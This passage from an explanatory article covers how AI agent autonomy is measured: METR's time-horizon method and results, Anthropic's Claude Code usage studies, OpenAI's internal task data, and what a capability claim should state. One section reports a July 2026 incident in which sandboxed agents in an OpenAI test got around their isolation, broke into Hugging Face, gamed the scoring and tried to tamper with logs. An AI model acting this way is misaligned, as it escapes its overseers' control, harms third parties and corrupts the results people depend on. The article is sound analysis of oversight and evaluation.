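Narrowing this reach takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Turning off all permission prompts needs no upkeep, but Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations. *Agent harness engineering* (Shaket, 2026) argues that the surrounding infrastructure still has to enforce permissions and sandboxing as more capabilities move into the model. The bank's limit works because it doesn't rely on the model to remember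 or respect it.

### How METR measures the length of task a model can finish

Tests of autonomy usually use something like the third set-up, with realistic tools and nothing valuable at risk. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the best-known measure from such tests, the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. METR then uses a separate set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for the model, and runs the agent six times on each real task, with a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating.

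Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's time horizon, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2, whatever b is. An 80% chance requires (t / h)^b to equal 0.25. If b were 1, which is only an assumption for illustration, an agent with a time horizon of 27 hours would reach 80% on tasks of about 6.75 hours.

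The curve is an average over many tasks. METR's GPT-5 agent had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a two-hour job with such an agent may therefore make no difference.

### The November 2026 results

By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November results, in which public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes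 the tasks as taking a person about a work week, though a standard work week is about 40 hours.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. In METR's original results for 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, which means they a little more than tripled each year.

Such growth rates depend on treating each doubling of task length as an equal step. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalyzing results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which is some reassurance about the recent trend.

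The human times for long tasks are less certain than those for short ones. METR (2026) reported that, in the task collection it introduced in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions. The other times were estimates. Choices in the analysis also matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. An error of that size hardly affects the conclusion that models have improved enormously, but it could easily reverse the order of two leading models.

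METR also tried tasks without a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour figure does not cover such tasks.

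### How people use agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how much independence people give agents. It used complete sessions from Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from the service that connects other companies' programs to Claude.

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because many new users joined or people returned from their holidays with more routine work.

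More experienced Claude Code users gave it more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

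That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching carefully. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which they could notice without reading the commands. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since those who disliked giving an agent so much freedom had more reason to stop using it.

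On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. About 12% of the stops Claude initiated were to request missing credentials or other access. In those cases, missing access limited how long the agent could work alone, regardless of the model's capability.

The sample of single tool calls covers many more kinds of agent. Claude classified the calls from their context, with these results:

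| What the call appeared to involve | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person in the loop in some way | 73% |
| An action that nobody could reverse, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The figure could also miss some involvement, because a customer's employees may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it. Being "in the loop in some way" also means much less than approving the call. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

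The 0.8% sounds negligible, but it is a share of calls, and one run can contain hundreds. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a run of 200 calls included at least one would be

1 − 0.992^200 ≈ 0.80, or 80%.

The true share of runs with an irreversible call is surely lower, because these calls are concentrated in certain jobs, like answering customers. An agent that only edits code might never make one. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions were real, such as whether a financial trade in the sample took place in a market or only in a simulation.

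### Why the two measures are hard to compare

A time horizon of 27 hours and a median turn of 45 seconds measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that people use almost none of the autonomy models could handle.

| | METR's time horizon | Anthropic's turn length |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The time a skilled person would need for the task | The time Claude works before it stops |
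| Who chooses the tasks | METR | The user |
| What a person can do during the run | Nothing | Interrupt, answer questions and, in some modes, approve calls |
| What a mistake can affect | A test environment | Often the user's own files and accounts |

Anthropic's study compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with about 42 minutes for the longest one in a thousand turns, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If Claude worked seven times as fast as a person, it would do 4.9 hours of human work in 42 minutes, and the apparent gap would disappear. Its real speed varies by task, so this calculation shows only that the raw numbers can't establish a gap.

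Short turns also don't reliably show that a user distrusts the agent. A request for a one-line change produces a short turn however much freedom the user allows, and Claude may end a turn early to ask a question because the request was vague.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Its better evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily across model releases. If ability were the only limit, they should have jumped when new models came out. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both trends suggest that people's habits and trust take time to adjust to a new model. But product improvements or clearer requests could also have produced these trends, and Anthropic could not separate the causes.

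### Newer figures from real work

The February study covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, which ran until April 2026, reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That average doesn't show how many of those hours the agent worked unattended.

OpenAI has published figures that are easier to compare with METR's. *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents and sorts real tasks by how long a person would need. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that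 agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a time horizon much shorter than 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the task length that agents complete 80% of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do at work.

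The size of his ratio is uncertain. He estimated the models' time horizons from an index that combines many benchmark scores, rather than using horizons METR had measured for them. Critics have pointed out that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the delegated tasks may be easier or harder than the researchers' work as a whole.

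Still, METR gives reasons to expect a gap in this direction. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. The people it times also lack that background, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by an experienced colleague. In METR's follow-up work, agents also did substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole result than when automated tests checked it.

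This weakens the argument that users give models less autonomy than they can handle. A programmer who stops an agent every few minutes may have learned that it fails on her kind of project, even if it would complete a tidy benchmark task of the same length. To find out whether she is too cautious, someone would have to let the agent continue on the same tasks and compare the results.

### The Hugging Face break-in

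In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings on the week of July 7 to 13.

OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes to keep them isolated from one another, but the agents communicated through an unauthorized message board. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, from Argentina's national defense university (UNDEF), cites METR's figures of more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and 700 agents that joined the attack.

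The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first reported that the agents aimed to steal the test's solutions. The investigators concluded that most of the effort went into learning how the scoring worked. At least one agent recognized another's activity as malicious and took no part in it.

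The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, so they could examine only part of what had happened. According to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions except where the text marks it. METR has since called for AI companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

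The testers intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, but the boundary they set up did not stop agents from reaching each other or the outside world. The cheating also made the scores unreliable.

### What a capability claim has to state

"The model can pay invoices on its own" could describe any of the last three set-ups in the invoice example, including the one in which the payments fail. A usable claim says what the testers ran and what happened. For a test with the bank's imitation service, it might contain these entries:

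| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release and its reasoning setting |
| Tools | A shell and a tool for reading files |
| Scaffold | A ReAct loop, with its version number and full instructions |
| Permissions | All calls ran without approval |
| Reach | Copied company files and the bank's test service, with test credentials and no other network access |
| Step budget | At most 50 tool calls per run |
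| Attempts | 20 runs, of which 17 paid every invoice correctly |
| Human interventions | None during the runs; after a practice run, a tester added one sentence to the instructions |

Permissions and reach need separate entries because an agent may run every command without approval inside a sandbox that contains nothing of value, or need approval for every command on a computer that controls a bank account. The entry for reach should also include how the testers checked it, for example from network records stored outside the sandbox. An entry based only on intended boundaries can be falsely reassuring, as OpenAI's would have been in July.

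A success rate is more reliable when it comes from more attempts. Seventeen successes in 20 runs is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. If the testers had reported only their best run, readers could not tell whether the agent nearly always works or got lucky once. The step budget matters most when an agent fails, because the agent may have run out of calls. Even with a generous budget, a failure in one scaffold gives only a lower bound on the model's ability.

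The record of interventions should include hints, restarts, repairs to tools, decisions to approve or refuse calls, and any unclear command that a person interpreted for the agent. People who approve calls may miss most of the dangerous ones, as happened in Anthropic's experiment with a planted command, but a single refusal can still prevent a costly mistake. A tester who refused the $9,000 payment would have changed the result, and the agent should get no credit for catching the error.

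A claim with these entries still applies only to the set-up it describes. The company could reasonably infer from the 17 successes that the agent can read its invoice list and run the payment program. But the test service may not enforce a spending limit, so the company would have to check separately that the bank's limit works before connecting the agent to the live account.
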